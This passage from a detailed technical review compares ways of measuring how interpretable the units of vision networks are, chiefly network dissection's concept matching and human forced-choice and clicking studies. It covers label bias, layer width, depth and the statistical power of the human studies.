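The link between locality and click scores could partly be an artefact, because both come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE heatmaps are less reliable for diffuse features, people could understand such a feature well and still get a low click score.

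The scoring formula doesn't favour focal features. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a person clicking at random would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, and *m* tends to be higher when a few pixels are much stronger than the rest. Random clicks average 0.50 at *m* = 0.5 but only 0.40 at *m* = 0.7. Random clicks therefore tend to score lower on focal features, which makes the high scores of the models that have them more impressive.

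The description task provides a partly independent check. The plausibility score uses crops centred on the peak of the RISE heatmap, but the ranking was almost the same when the researchers used whole images. Agreement between descriptions is calculated without heatmaps, and it also rises with locality. However, the heatmaps were part of the explanation, so they still influenced what people wrote.

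Zimmermann and colleagues found no such link. The local contrast in a unit's activation maps hardly predicted its score. But the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies made different comparisons. The 2023 study compared units within a model and averaged the contrast over ImageNet's validation images, many of which may barely activate the unit. The 2026 study compared averages for whole models and calculated locality from the nine images that activate each feature most. The tasks also differ, since people can choose between two photographs without knowing where the feature is, but have to locate it in the clicking task. The simplest way to settle this would be to compare locality and scores across the roughly 6,000 individual features in the 2026 study, within each model.

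An experiment that changes a model provides better evidence than a comparison of finished models. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. In the clicking task, with 119 participants, the original scored 71.2% and the fine-tuned version scored 86.8%. The fine-tuned version's features also looked more local, although the researchers judged this by eye.

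This supports the idea that locality matters, but it weakens the claim that fine-grained agreement doesn't matter. Fine-tuning on fine-grained judgements raised agreement with them from 86.8% to 95.5%. The six models in the larger study all had agreement between 83.5% and 87.8%, which may be too narrow a range to reveal an effect.

The fine-tuning study also gives a reason to be cautious about smaller gaps. In that study, DINOv3 scored 6.9 points higher than DINOv2, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for variation between participants and between images. ViT-B's lead over CLIP and DINOv3 in the six-transformer study is about the same size, and the tests in that study don't account for this variation.

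### No clear correlation with task performance

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are unrelated. They compared the scores with performance on three tasks: classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions, and recognizing which patches belong to the same object. None of the correlations was significant:

| Task | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
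| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing images into regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches by object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant. All six correlations for classification and for dividing images into regions are negative. The correlation of −0.48 between classification and clicking is close to the correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and the Machine Interpretability Score across 835 models. The results are therefore compatible with either a moderate trade-off or no relationship.

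The fine-tuned DINOv2 shows a clearer trade-off, since its ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77% as its features became easier to locate. This loss may be avoidable, because DINOv3 is as accurate as DINOv2 and its click score in the six-transformer study is almost nine points higher. DINOv3 was trained explicitly to encourage local features, but it also differs from DINOv2 in other ways, including the amount and selection of training data.

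### Supervised and self-supervised models

In both network dissection and the six-transformer study, supervised models rank above self-supervised ones. Bau and colleagues found this by counting unique detectors in AlexNets, and Colin and colleagues found it in much newer transformers using learned features and people's responses. The agreement is notable because the studies differ in which models they compared, what they examined in them and how they measured it.

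One possible explanation is that class labels encourage a model to organize images into categories that people use. This fits the results for coarse-grained agreement, where ViT-B scores much higher than either DINO model. But CLIP scores as high as ViT-B there and is still 6.3 points behind it in clicking, so broad categories cannot be the whole explanation.

The choice of images may also favour the supervised models. Colin and colleagues used ImageNet to train the autoencoders, select the features and explain them to participants. The supervised models learned to recognize ImageNet's classes, while the foundation models learned from broader collections and may have many clear features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet. Repeating the study with images from another source would show how much of the gap is due to ImageNet.

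## How the choice of models, layers and totals changes the ranking

Network dissection and the human study define an interpretable unit differently. They also include different models, take units from different layers and combine unit scores into a model score in different ways. Any of these choices can change a ranking.

### Three designs in both rankings

The human averages are too close together to give a clear order, so the table below uses the Machine Interpretability Score, which estimates the same quantity automatically.

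| Design | Place in network dissection (of 5) | Place by automatic score (of the 9 models in the human study) |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4th | 1st |
| ResNet | 1st (ResNet-152) | 3rd (ResNet-50); CLIP, wide and robust versions 2nd, 4th and 5th |
| DenseNet | 2nd (DenseNet-161) | 6th (DenseNet-201) |
| VGG | 3rd (VGG-16) | not among the nine |
| AlexNet | 5th | not among the nine |
| ViT | not tested | 7th (ViT-B) and 9th (CLIP ViT-B) |
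| ConvNeXt | not tested | 8th (ConvNeXt-B) |

Five designs make ten pairs. Seven include AlexNet or VGG, which leaves three to compare across the two rankings. Both rankings place ResNet above DenseNet, but they differ on how GoogLeNet compares with each of those two models. The low scores of ViT and ConvNeXt don't contradict network dissection, because neither dissection study tested those designs.

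The human responses don't clearly reverse the dissection order for these two pairs either. Zimmermann and colleagues found that most differences between models were not significant, so their results mainly show that the designs with more unique detectors have no visible advantage. The automatic score does reverse the network dissection order, ranking GoogLeNet above VGG-16 and VGG-16 above ResNet-50, but the three scores lie within 3.4 points of one another.

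The use of different versions doesn't explain the conflict, since GoogLeNet also scored higher than ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 in the survey of 835 models.

### Counts, ratios and averages

A count of unique detectors might favour large networks, as Zhou and colleagues warn. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose there are 200 concepts, all equally likely, and every unit has a 30% chance of matching one of them. A given unit then matches a given concept with probability 0.3/200 = 0.0015. The probability that none of a layer's *n* units matches that concept is (1 − 0.0015)^*n*, so the expected number of unique detectors is

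200 × (1 − (1 − 0.3/200)^*n*).

| Units in the layer | Units that match a concept | Unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 77 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 154 | 107 | 0.21 |
| 768 | 230 | 137 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 307 | 157 | 0.15 |
| 2,048 | 614 | 191 | 0.09 |

The units are equally good in all five layers, yet the widest layer has three times as many unique detectors as the narrowest. Dividing by the number of units reverses the order, so neither number isolates the quality of single units. The count rises with width because each additional unit is another chance to match a new concept, but the ratio falls because a growing share of the matches are duplicates.

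ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG has the most per unit. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16, 1,024 in GoogLeNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. This difference in width could explain both ResNet's lead over VGG in the count and VGG's lead over ResNet in the ratio.

Layer width cannot explain VGG's lead over GoogLeNet in the same way. VGG has more unique detectors with half as many units, so its ratio of unique detectors to units must be more than twice GoogLeNet's. VGG also beats AlexNet on both measures, even though AlexNet's narrower layer should give it an advantage in the ratio. The automatic score puts GoogLeNet slightly ahead of VGG-16, so some of the disagreement with that score remains after allowing for width.

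The ratio might look like the natural counterpart of the human average, because both take the number of units into account. But clear duplicates raise the human average and lower the ratio. A closer counterpart is the share of units that match any concept. The object counts in the workshop paper by Zhou and colleagues allow a comparison of all three measures for two designs:

| Network | Training data | Different objects detected | Different objects per 100 units | Share of units that detect an object |
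|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 21 | 8.2 | 19% |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 75 | 3.7 | 42% |
| AlexNet | Places | 40 | 15.6 | 32% |
| ResNet | Places | 84 | 4.1 | 38% |

ResNet leads AlexNet by count and by share, which is something like an average, although its lead by share is small for the networks trained on Places. AlexNet leads by ratio. The same figures for GoogLeNet would be more useful, because its position differs between the two rankings.

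The measures can also conflict when the layers are equally wide. In MIT CSAIL's results for self-supervised AlexNets, one of the networks trained on camera motion has a larger share of matching units than the network trained on sound (60 of 256 against 48 of 256) but matches fewer concepts (16 against 21).

A layer can have a high share of matching units after very little training. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the fourth convolutional layer of a barely trained network, where 43% of the units match a concept. This is slightly more than the 40% that MIT CSAIL reports for the last layer of a fully trained AlexNet. But at least 19 of the matching units in the barely trained layer detect grass, and the layer covers 20 concepts, compared with 64 in the trained layer. An average would rate the two layers about equally, which is reasonable for measuring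 how a typical unit behaves, but not for measuring how much of the visual world the units cover.

One way to compare coverage fairly would be to sample the same number of units from every layer. Drawing 256 of ResNet's 2,048 units at random, for example, would give each unit a one-in-eight chance of inclusion. If the 774 object detectors in the Places version were spread evenly over its 84 objects, each object would have about nine detectors. The chance of missing all nine detectors for a given object would be about 30%, so the sample would cover about 60 objects, compared with AlexNet's 40. For the ImageNet versions, the figures are 59 for ResNet and 21 for AlexNet.

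These are upper limits for ResNet, because the expected number is lower if the detectors are spread unevenly across objects. If a few objects account for most of the detectors, many of the others will be missing from the sample. ResNet's lead in coverage could survive a correction for width, but the totals alone don't show that it does.

### AlexNets with wider layers

The most direct evidence on width comes from Bau and colleagues, who widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers at the end of the network, averaged each unit's activation map into a single number and connected these numbers directly to the output. When trained on Places365, this network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but had many more concept detectors and many more unique detectors.

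Zhou and colleagues later built a second version in which they also tripled the earlier convolutional layers, except for the first. It was about half a point more accurate than the standard one and had more unique detectors in every convolutional layer. A network can therefore rise many places in a ranking by number of unique detectors while its accuracy hardly changes.

The comparison with the standard AlexNet mixes two changes, the extra width and a different ending to the network. In the standard version, several fully connected layers can recombine the units' activations before producing class scores. In the widened version, the class scores depend directly on the units' averages, which might lead each unit to detect something useful on its own. Testing an AlexNet with the new ending but only 256 units in its last convolutional layer would separate the two effects.

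The researchers then widened the last layer to 1,024 and 2,048 units, which did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. In the invented example, going from 768 to 2,048 units raises the expected number by almost 40%, from 137 to 191. The simple model therefore overstates the effect of width in a real network, at least beyond a certain point. The additional units may match concepts less often, or mostly duplicate detectors for the most common concepts.

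Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help classify scenes. ResNet-152 could help decide between these explanations, because its last layer has 2,048 units, as many as the widest AlexNet, and one tested version was trained on the same Places365 images. If that version has clearly more unique detectors than the widest AlexNet, a shortage of useful concepts cannot be what limited AlexNet, and width alone cannot explain ResNet's lead.

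The plateau and GoogLeNet's position below VGG both weaken the simplest objection to network dissection, that a wide enough layer will always win. But increasing the width from 256 to 768 units did make a large difference, and the standard AlexNet in the ranking has 256. It may therefore rank last more because of the width of its final layer than because of its age or depth.

Width affects the human average less directly, because extra units change an average only if they are easier or harder to understand than the existing ones. In the automatic survey, relatively wide layers scored somewhat higher, but width explained little of the variation between individual layers.

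### Where the units come from

Network dissection compares designs by their last convolutional layers, a choice that may not suit all of them equally well. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show the two best-matching units in each of three networks for the concepts "house", "dog", "train", "plant" and "airplane":

| Network | Best matches in the last layer or module | Best matches in an earlier one |
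|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 9 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 3 | 7 |

All seven of GoogLeNet's earlier units are in layer 4e, two modules before the end. Five concepts are too few to show that 4e also has more unique detectors in total than the last layer. But if it does, comparing last layers underrates GoogLeNet, the design on which the two rankings disagree. Comparing each network's best layer instead would test this.

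The human study drew a layer first and then a unit within it, so a model's score is in effect an average over layers, not over all its units. Zimmermann and colleagues left out only the first convolutional layers, whose filters researchers can inspect directly, and some other types of layer, which depended on the model's design.

Suppose a model has an early layer of 64 units that people predict correctly 70% of the time, and a last layer of 2,048 units that they predict correctly 85% of the time. The model scores 77.5% if the layers have equal weight and 84.5% if the units do. If only the last layer counts, it scores 85%.

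For most convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues included convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of blocks with shortcut connections. For the transformers, they used only the feedforward layers. For GoogLeNet, they followed earlier studies and used only the last layers of each Inception module. If units at the end of a module are easier to understand, this gave GoogLeNet an advantage over ResNet, because many of ResNet's units came from inside its blocks.

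The choice of layers is unlikely to fully explain GoogLeNet's small lead among human participants, because GoogLeNet also came first in the automatic survey, which covered nearly all the layers of each model. But the survey doesn't show how much of the lead came from that choice.

The human data also cover too few units per layer to rank the models by their last layers. GoogLeNet has nine Inception modules, so about nine of its 84 units should come from the last one. ResNet-50 has more than a hundred eligible layers, so most of them contributed one unit or none. Comparing people's answers with network dissection on the same layer would require new responses. An easier first step would be to rank the models by the automatic scores of their last convolutional layers.

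### Depth within a network

The choice of layer matters only if interpretability changes with depth. Network dissection finds a clear change in what units detect. Zhou and colleagues have a set of human descriptions for AlexNet trained on Places205, which shows this change without relying on the 0.04 cut-off. Three raters each wrote a short phrase for a unit after seeing the image patches that activate it most, and other raters judged whether the chosen phrase was valid. These are the units whose descriptions passed:

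| Layer | Units | Units with a valid description | Colours and textures | Objects, parts and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 2 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 | 26 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 | 137 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 | 158 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 | 151 |

Conv4 has the most describable units, but conv5 has the highest percentage of describable units. That percentage rises only moderately with depth, from 59% in the first layer to 76% in the last, while what the units detect changes almost completely, from colours and textures to objects. The few remaining units detect materials.

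Counting unique detectors exaggerates the benefit of depth because Broden has far more labels for objects than for simple patterns. It has only eleven colours, so the 36 conv1 units that people described as colour detectors could add at most eleven concepts to the count, however clear they are, while 36 object detectors could add up to 36.

Two layers in the dissection results show a similar pattern. MIT CSAIL reports *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* for a third convolutional layer. The last layer of the trained AlexNet has 102 matching units, but they cover 64 concepts. The two results come from different stages of training, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

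The human study found much less change with depth. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the unit scores in each layer and, for most models, found no substantial correlation with the layer's position. This is compatible with the dissection results, since a unit that detects red can be as easy to predict as one that detects buses. But many of the layer averages come from very few units, so a moderate trend would be easy to miss. In the automatic survey, scores did vary with depth. They fall, rise and then drop again in the last tenth of the network, where network dissection makes its comparison.

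The two CLIP models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, were the exceptions, with later layers much easier to understand than earlier ones. The correlation between depth and interpretability was highly significant in both, but much smaller in the versions trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large dataset may make later layers more interpretable but earlier ones less so. However, the training task changed along with the data, so training on captions could be responsible instead.

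This layer effect complicates the study's finding that more data did not help. If one model scored 80% in every layer and another rose steadily from 70% in the first layer to 90% in the last, both would average 80%. But the second would be 10 points ahead in the last layer, enough to count as a practically relevant difference by the study's own standard. A ranking by late layers might therefore put the CLIP models above their ImageNet counterparts, even though the average over all layers shows no advantage.

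The layer effect is less likely to explain the conflict over GoogLeNet. Neither GoogLeNet nor the standard ResNet-50 was among the exceptions, so the human data give no sign that ResNet-50 would rank above GoogLeNet if only its later layers were counted.

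## Whether a unit that matches a named concept is one people understand

If the units that match a labelled concept are not the ones people understand, then we cannot reconcile the network dissection and psychophysics rankings by choosing other layers or counting differently.

A unit can be easy to recognize without matching any label. Zhou and colleagues mention a detector for the corner of a room, which is hard to name and doesn't appear in Broden. Someone who saw nine photographs of room corners could still pick out a tenth. Zhou and colleagues also mention a detector for the legs of wooden stools. Broden's nearest label is "chair", which covers much more than a leg, so the IoU would be low.

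Conversely, a unit can pass the 0.04 cut-off for "car" even though most of its active region lies on other things. If those things have nothing in common, the reference images will show no clear pattern and people will have to guess.

Network dissection's label for a unit can also differ from the name people give the same pattern. In the fourth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, network dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", which people called "windows". Both units are fairly easy to understand, so a mismatch in labels doesn't prove that a unit is confusing.

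### What raters thought of the labels

Zhou and colleagues asked online raters to judge the labels for AlexNet. A rater saw fifteen images with the unit's active patches highlighted, together with a word or short phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the units in an earlier study. The raters didn't know which were which. These are the average shares of "yes" votes:

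| Layer | Human-written descriptions | Network dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 91% | 71% |

The method's labels are best in the last layer, the one the ranking uses. Even there, their quality depends on the type of concept. Raters approved the labels 75% of the time for units that detect objects but only 39% for units that detect textures, compared with 90% and 96% for the human-written descriptions. For scenes, the method's labels did slightly better than the human-written ones (86% to 81%).

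The comparison includes only units for which raters had already accepted the human-written description, which favours those descriptions. It also leaves out 62 of the 256 units in conv5, so we cannot tell how often network dissection gives a confident label to a unit that makes no sense to people. All the units come from AlexNet, so the check cannot show whether the labels are equally good in ResNet or GoogLeNet.

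Approving a label is also easier than predicting a unit's activations. Suppose a unit responds to round white plates and has the label "plate". A rater who sees fifteen round white plates will approve the label because it fits all of them. But someone who relies on the label will wrongly expect the unit to respond to a square blue plate. Raters see only images that activate the unit, so they can't learn from the task which plates don't activate it.

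A related experiment suggests that concept names don't help people much in predicting a network's output. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict which scene a network would recognize in a photograph. Participants given a list of eight weighted concepts for each scene were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those given ten example images. Each group had 25 people and scores varied widely, so this difference could easily be chance. Participants predicted the network's final decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about units.

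### What the thresholds can and cannot change

The models ranked in the same order at other IoU cut-offs, but every cut-off uses the same labels and activation threshold, so the stable ranking cannot rule out a bias in either. It also doesn't show that people understand the units that score above any of the cut-offs.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method because even its best published examples have an IoU of only about 0.30, which the paper interprets as a 30% match. This is a little harsh, because two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.30 share 46% of their area, but at the cut-off of 0.04 they share only 8%. The critique also claims that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with the workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, where about 40% of the units detect an object.

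The activation threshold excludes very rare concepts as well as the large backgrounds mentioned earlier. If a concept covers a share *c* of the pixels, and *c* is below 0.005, no unit can reach an IoU above roughly *c* / 0.005. A concept covering less than 0.02% of the pixels therefore cannot have a detector.

Broden accepts a concept with as few as ten examples. If each example fills a tenth of its image, the ten together cover the area of one full image. About 30,000 images have object labels, so *c* is about 0.003% and the highest possible IoU is about 0.007. No network can get credit for such a concept, even if one of its units detects it accurately.

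These limits are the same for every network, but they lower a network's score only if it has units for very rare or very large things. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether a different activation threshold would change the order of the models.

### Scene images and networks trained on scenes

Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, and Broden's labels may be part of the reason. All of Broden's scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, come from ADE20k, a dataset of scenes. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) reports that 267 of the 365 classes in Places365 have names that appear among Broden's concepts. A network trained on Places365 can therefore get credit for units that detect its own classes.

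The scene labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the workshop paper counted only objects and the Places networks still came out ahead. But the images could also matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by running network dissection twice on an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365, once with the ADE20k part of Broden and once with the Pascal part. In the penultimate layer, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off both times. Here are four of them:

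| Unit | Best label with ADE20k | IoU | Best label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.072 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

About half of the units got very different labels from the two sets of images. The number is 60 in the paper's main text and 69 in its appendix, presumably because some cases, such as "runway" and "airplane", are a matter of judgement.

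Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that these units are polysemantic and detect both things, because a unit's IoU for the label from the other dataset was nearly always below 0.04. But many of these values are exactly zero, and some may be zero because the other dataset lacks that label, even though the unit responds to the concept. For example, units labelled "bus" with Pascal score zero for "bus" with ADE20k, where the label for the vehicle seems to be "autobus".

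The ranking uses the number of different concepts, which also depends on the choice of images. The appendix lists the labels of all 123 units. The same units get about 57 different labels with ADE20k and 45 with Pascal.

Part of this difference could reflect ADE20k's larger vocabulary, which would help any network. But ADE20k also seems to resemble Places more closely than Pascal does. When Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained a Places network's final layer to reproduce its original predictions, the retrained network matched 75.7% of them using ADE20k images and 63.7% using Pascal images.

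They recommend using labelled images that resemble a network's training data. This makes sense for explaining one network, but a ranking needs the same images for every network. Counting detectors using only Pascal images, in networks of the same design trained on Places and on ImageNet, would show how much of the lead comes from ADE20k. This problem affects the ranking of designs less, because the researchers trained each design on both kinds of data.

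### Do "bus detectors" detect buses?

In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues tested some of the labels on different images. They took every unit that Zhou and colleagues had labelled as a bus detector in one layer each of VGG-16 and two GoogLeNets. They ran 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of them from three classes of bus, through the networks and counted the buses among the 100 images that activated each unit most.

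The following table summarizes their figures for individual units. The medians and correlations are calculated from those figures.

| Network | Bus detectors | Buses in the top 100, best unit | Median unit | Unit with the highest IoU | Correlation between IoU and number of buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on Places365 | 7 | 53 | 19 | 45 and 53 (two units tied) | 0.98 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places365 | 17 | 41 | 6 | 27 | 0.42 |
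| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 58 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 |

A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so most of these units respond to buses more than to other things. But for the typical GoogLeNet unit, about 95 of the 100 images that activate it most strongly show something else. Eight of the 25 units in the ImageNet version, including the one with the highest IoU, have no buses in their top 100.

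They illustrate poor hit rates and false alarms with a more detailed analysis of AlexNet. One unit seems to detect monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show one. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of the 1,241 butterflies in the dataset. At the threshold that best separates butterflies from other images, more than 99% of the images above it show something else.

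The second figure sounds worse than it is, because butterflies make up less than 0.2% of the images. Even if a unit responded to every butterfly and to only 18% of the other images, 99% of its responses would be false alarms. The low hit rate is harder to explain. This unit is in a fully connected layer, which network dissection doesn't score, but the same problem can affect a convolutional unit.

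The definition of a concept detector offers a partial defence. Network dissection scores regions rather than image classes. An ImageNet image has a single class label, so a photograph labelled "traffic light" could also contain a bus, and a bus detector that responded to it would be working correctly. The method also does not require a detector to separate images with buses from images without them.

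This defence does not fully justify the labels. Buses in the background are unlikely to explain why a unit's 100 strongest images include none from the three bus classes. More plausibly, "bus" was the best available label for the unit on Broden's images, and ImageNet contains other things that activate it more. Someone who knew only the label would predict the unit's responses badly, but someone who saw its strongest ImageNet images might predict them well if those images have something in common.

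The results also raise a doubt about comparing models by IoU, which Zhou and colleagues consider comparable across networks. In VGG-16, the IoU of these bus detectors closely tracks the number of buses, but in the two GoogLeNets it does not, so the same IoU may mean different things in different designs. The test covers only one concept, and the GoogLeNet units come from layer 4e rather than the last layer. Repeating it with more concepts would show whether some designs score well despite having less reliable detectors.

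### Larger vocabularies

Later methods can give units labels that Broden doesn't contain. Compositional explanations combine Broden's concepts using "and", "or" and "not". According to *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021), the search starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps the combinations with the highest IoU. Simpler labels remain candidates throughout, so the final IoU cannot be lower than that of the best single concept.

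This means at least as many units would pass the cut-off in every model. But counting different labels would become less informative, because many units could have a combination of their own. The count would then approach the number of units and favour wide layers even more than it does now.

Two other methods don't need images with labelled regions. MILAN uses a network trained on people's descriptions of units to write a caption for the images that activate a unit most strongly. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to measure how well each word in a list fits each image, then chooses the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. The standard list has 20,000 common English words.

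Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels given to the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where each unit's correct label is its class name. For the 267 classes whose names are in Broden, network dissection found the exact name 44% of the time, and CLIP-Dissect found it 58% of the time using the same images and concepts. Network dissection can therefore miss the right word even when Broden contains it.

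A larger vocabulary of concepts could change how networks rank by training data. Fifty units that each detect a different ImageNet dog breed would count as one concept in Broden. If the vocabulary named breeds, they could count as fifty, and the Places networks' lead might shrink or disappear. ResNet might also extend its lead over the other designs if finer labels separated some of its many apparent duplicates.

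These predictions remain untested, because the newer studies mostly compare labelling methods rather than models. Some also leave out the units that matter most for a ranking. In one experiment in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), volunteers rated descriptions of 200 ResNet-50 units from 1 to 5, with two ratings planned per unit. The averages of about 3.9 exclude units that the raters considered uninterpretable, and only 276 of the planned 400 evaluations remained. The averages therefore measure how good the descriptions are for clear units but not how many units are clear.

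Researchers still use network dissection to name directions in a layer, including ones that don't correspond to units. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn such directions without labels, then use network dissection to name them and compare their interpretability with that of other sets of directions. They call this a best-effort approach because the limited labels may disadvantage directions learned without supervision. Self-supervised networks could face the same disadvantage in a ranking of models.

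### Scoring the same units both ways

Colin and colleagues claim in their 2026 study that network dissection "conflates concept alignment with interpretability" and that the two don't necessarily coincide. Their evidence, which doesn't involve Broden, comes partly from the similarity judgements described earlier, where only agreement on broad categories rose with interpretability. They also measured how far each of the six transformers relies on the same parts of an image as people do, and found no significant correlation between this and interpretability (0.14 for the clicking task).

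These are properties of whole models. A model's similarity scores can agree with people's judgments even if none of its units matches a concept, since rotating a layer changes its units but not the distances between images. The study therefore doesn't show that units with a good Broden match are hard to understand.

The most direct test would be to score the same units with network dissection and the forced-choice test, but no published study seems to have done this. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They score a unit by how similar its five strongest images are to one another. To check their similarity measure, they used it to answer the trials from the 2023 human study and compared its choices with people's for four layers of ResNet-50. The match was moderate in the two earlier layers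 and weaker in the later ones, but the comparison didn't involve named concepts.

For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, there are at least three estimates of how many of the last convolutional layer's 256 units detect objects:

| Method | Units that detect an object |
|---|---|
| People describe the strongest image patches | 59 (23%) |
| Network dissection | 49 (19%) |
| People look for a common object in synthetic images | 11 (4%) |

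The first two figures come from studies described earlier. The third comes from Gale and colleagues, who showed volunteers 100 synthetic images per unit and counted the units for which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object, animal or place. Network dissection's total is close to the first human estimate, but the two methods may have picked different units. The two human estimates differ by a factor of five, probably in part because synthetic images are harder to understand and the 80% rule is strict.

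Most of the data for a direct comparison already exist. Zimmermann and colleagues published human scores for 767 units, and scoring those units with network dissection would take only one pass of Broden through each of the nine models. With 84 units per model, a correlation above about 0.21 would be statistically significant. A strong correlation within each model would mean that the two methods largely rate the same units as interpretable, and that their rankings of models differ because of how researchers choose and combine units. A correlation near zero would mean that units that match a named concept more closely are little or no easier for people to predict.

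## Whether the forced-choice test can tell models apart

In the 2023 human study, people answered about 80% of trials correctly for each of the nine models. The models' units may be about equally easy to predict. But the test could miss a difference between models if it sampled too few units, if the trials were too easy, or if people could solve them without understanding the unit.

The forced-choice test can detect some differences. When people saw feature visualizations instead of natural exemplars, the robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than most other models. On ResNet-50, dictionary directions scored 5 to 9 points higher than single units. It remains unclear how large a difference between models has to be for the test to detect it.

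### How large a difference the study could detect

Before the main study, Zimmermann and colleagues carried out a power analysis, which estimates how many units researchers need to test to detect a difference of a given size. That number depends on how much units vary within a model. In the pilot study, where the two models' averages differed by 10 percentage points, the standard deviation was 15 points.

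The researchers wanted a 95% chance of detecting a difference this large, with a 1% risk of a false alarm per test to allow for up to five tests on the same data. They chose the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks, because unit scores mostly lie between 50% and 100% and don't follow a bell curve. They needed 86 units per model. With 30 responses per unit and 40 trials per participant, that would have required 64.5 participants, so they settled for 84 units and 63 participants.

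The table below extends this analysis from a difference of 10 points to smaller differences, using the same assumptions and a normal approximation. The last column accounts for nine models making 36 pairs rather than five. If the overall risk of a false alarm is 5%, the strictest threshold for any pair is 0.05/36, or about 0.14%.

| True difference | Chance of detecting it at the planned threshold (1%) | Chance at the strictest threshold for 36 pairs (0.14%) |
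|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 95% | 85% |
| 7 points | 65% | 40% |
| 5 points | 32% | 14% |
| 3 points | 10% | 3% |

The study would therefore probably miss a true difference of 5 points, even though people would make 25 mistakes per hundred trials on one model and 20 on the other. The models' similar scores are good evidence against differences of 10 points or more but provide little evidence about differences of 3 to 5 points. Even the 10-point gap from the pilot did not reappear in the main study when people saw natural exemplars.

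The researchers could have improved the precision without collecting more data. If the 15-point spread includes the noise from having only 30 responses per unit, dividing the same 2,520 responses among 252 units, with ten responses each, would have reduced the standard error of a model's average by about 30%. Scores for single units would be less reliable, but ranking models requires only the averages.

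### Harder trials

In the standard trials, the correct query image is one of the 200 ImageNet images that activate the unit most. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images:

| Difficulty | Position of the correct query image | ImageNet images that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | top 200 | fewer than 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | about 12,000 |
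| Hard | 95th percentile | about 60,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 180,000 |

The researchers also made the other query image less extreme but kept the same reference images. With natural exemplars, scores fell sharply at the medium level and further at the harder ones. With feature visualizations, scores dropped almost to 50% at the medium level. The researchers left feature visualizations out of the hard trials because their scores were already fairly low in the easy trials.

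An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 images do. If people had understood what the unit responds to in general, they should have recognized many such images. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is fairly limited.

The researchers also considered whether the harder trials are unfair. A unit might respond to one kind of image at the top of its range and to a different kind further down, so the references would give no information about the query images. If so, the distribution of the unit's activations might have separate peaks. They plotted the distribution for 15 random units from GoogLeNet and found a single peak with a smooth tail in each.

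This check doesn't fully answer the objection. It used a different network from the two in the experiment, and a single peak doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one thing. The unit in the earlier example outputs 2*w* + *s*, where *w* stands for wheels and *s* for snouts. Its strongest images would mostly show wheels, and snouts would become more common further down. Both features vary gradually in strength, so the distribution could still have a single peak. Someone who had seen only wheels among the references would fail on a snout. The trial would still be a fair test of whether the top images explain the unit, because here they don't.

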